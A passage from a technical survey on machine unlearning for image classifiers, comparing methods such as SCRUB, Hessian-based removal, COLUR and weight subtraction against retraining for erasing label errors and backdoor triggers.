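The simpler Hessian approximation seems the best compromise, since it is nearly as accurate as the detailed one and uses a fifth of the memory. But memory use grows with the number of tasks, and someone has to keep the records from the start.

The certificate means only that the model resembles one trained on the remaining data, so it doesn't help if that data contains the same errors. The tests also removed whole tasks, including their correct labels, although Hu and colleagues say the method extends easily to individual examples.

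### Damage to correct knowledge

Removal can also harm correct knowledge. In the trigger test on CIFAR-10, SSD lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by about nine points. In the test with cats and dogs, a method called SCRUB lowered accuracy on the other eight classes by about three points. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from its old answers on the identified errors while keeping them steady on other data. Further training on the remaining data caused no such harm in either test, but it failed to remove the trigger.

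These averages are a poor measure of how a removal affects the correct examples most at risk, which are those that resemble the errors. If a removal made a network ten points worse at recognising deer and didn't affect the nine other classes, average accuracy would fall by only one point. The cat and dog test is more informative because its main score covers only new photographs of the two classes involved. But that score still combines the cats that the removal corrected with any that it caused the network to misclassify. A more direct check would identify the correct examples most similar to each error before the removal, and report accuracy on them separately. Rare examples need particular attention because a search for errors may select them by mistake.

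Repeated removals add to the damage. With gradient-based removal, each request adds noise because the required noise depends on the summed influence of all the removed tasks. With Hessian-based removal, the order of requests matters. Hu and colleagues deleted the same CIFAR-100 tasks in two orders. In the first, each request concerned only tasks learned since the previous request. In the second, some requests reached further back, and with the detailed approximation the final weights were about twice as far from the retrained weights. The model had already learned later tasks from weights that included the earlier corrections, so small inaccuracies carried forward. People rarely discover labelling errors in the order they made them, so the second order is more realistic.

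### Erasure compared with retraining on cleaned data

When the training data still exist and someone has found the errors, retraining is the obvious alternative to unlearning. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared retraining with five unlearning methods. Each method ran for ten epochs, while retraining on the CIFAR datasets took 200. In most of the tests, they had added the errors themselves, so they could identify every error.

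Further training on the clean examples alone was often enough, and it nearly matched retraining when the errors were swaps between similar classes. When errors depended on the individual photograph, as human mistakes often do, giving each mislabelled photograph a random label and training on everything worked better. With half the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong in this way, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining's accuracy and took 1.2 minutes instead of 15.1. On Food-101N, a set of 310,000 web images of food with about 20% wrong labels, it reached 73.1% accuracy, about one point below retraining, in 41 minutes instead of 422. Each method was run only once on Food-101N.

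These are good results for erasure, but they look better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues mainly because the tests differ. De Santana and Cordeiro measured accuracy on new images and didn't check for hidden traces of the errors or try to recover them.

They also report that retraining can do harm. In some tests, they replaced CIFAR-10 photographs with arbitrarily labelled pictures of things outside its ten classes. With 60% of the photographs replaced, the original network scored 95.1% and one retrained without the replacements scored 91.0%. They suggest that the replacements still helped the network learn useful features. That is plausible, but two results are odd. The original network scored exactly the same with 30% replaced as with 60%. And when 30% were replaced and another 30% had wrong labels, retraining reached only 75.6%, though it should have used about 20,000 correct photographs,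 as in the 60% test.

A continual learner has usually lost most of its old data, so full retraining is rarely possible. If someone kept a copy of the model from before the noisy task, *COLUR* (2025) can use it to find probable labelling errors in that task's data. It looks for examples on which the copy and the current model confidently disagree, weakens what the current model learned from them, and trains it again on refined labels. This requires the noisy task's data, but no earlier data.

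Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, go further and use none of the original data. They collect a small set of similar images and deliberately give them the suspected type of error. Training the damaged model briefly on this set makes it worse and moves its weights from $w$ to $w'$. They then move the weights the opposite way:

$$w_{corrected}=w-a\,(w'-w)$$

where $a$ sets the size of the correction. They report that this recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and almost eliminates triggers. It could help with an error that comes to light a year after training, when methods such as ErrorEraser no longer have the data they need. But someone has to know what type of error to imitate, and if they guess wrong, the subtraction could remove correct knowledge instead.
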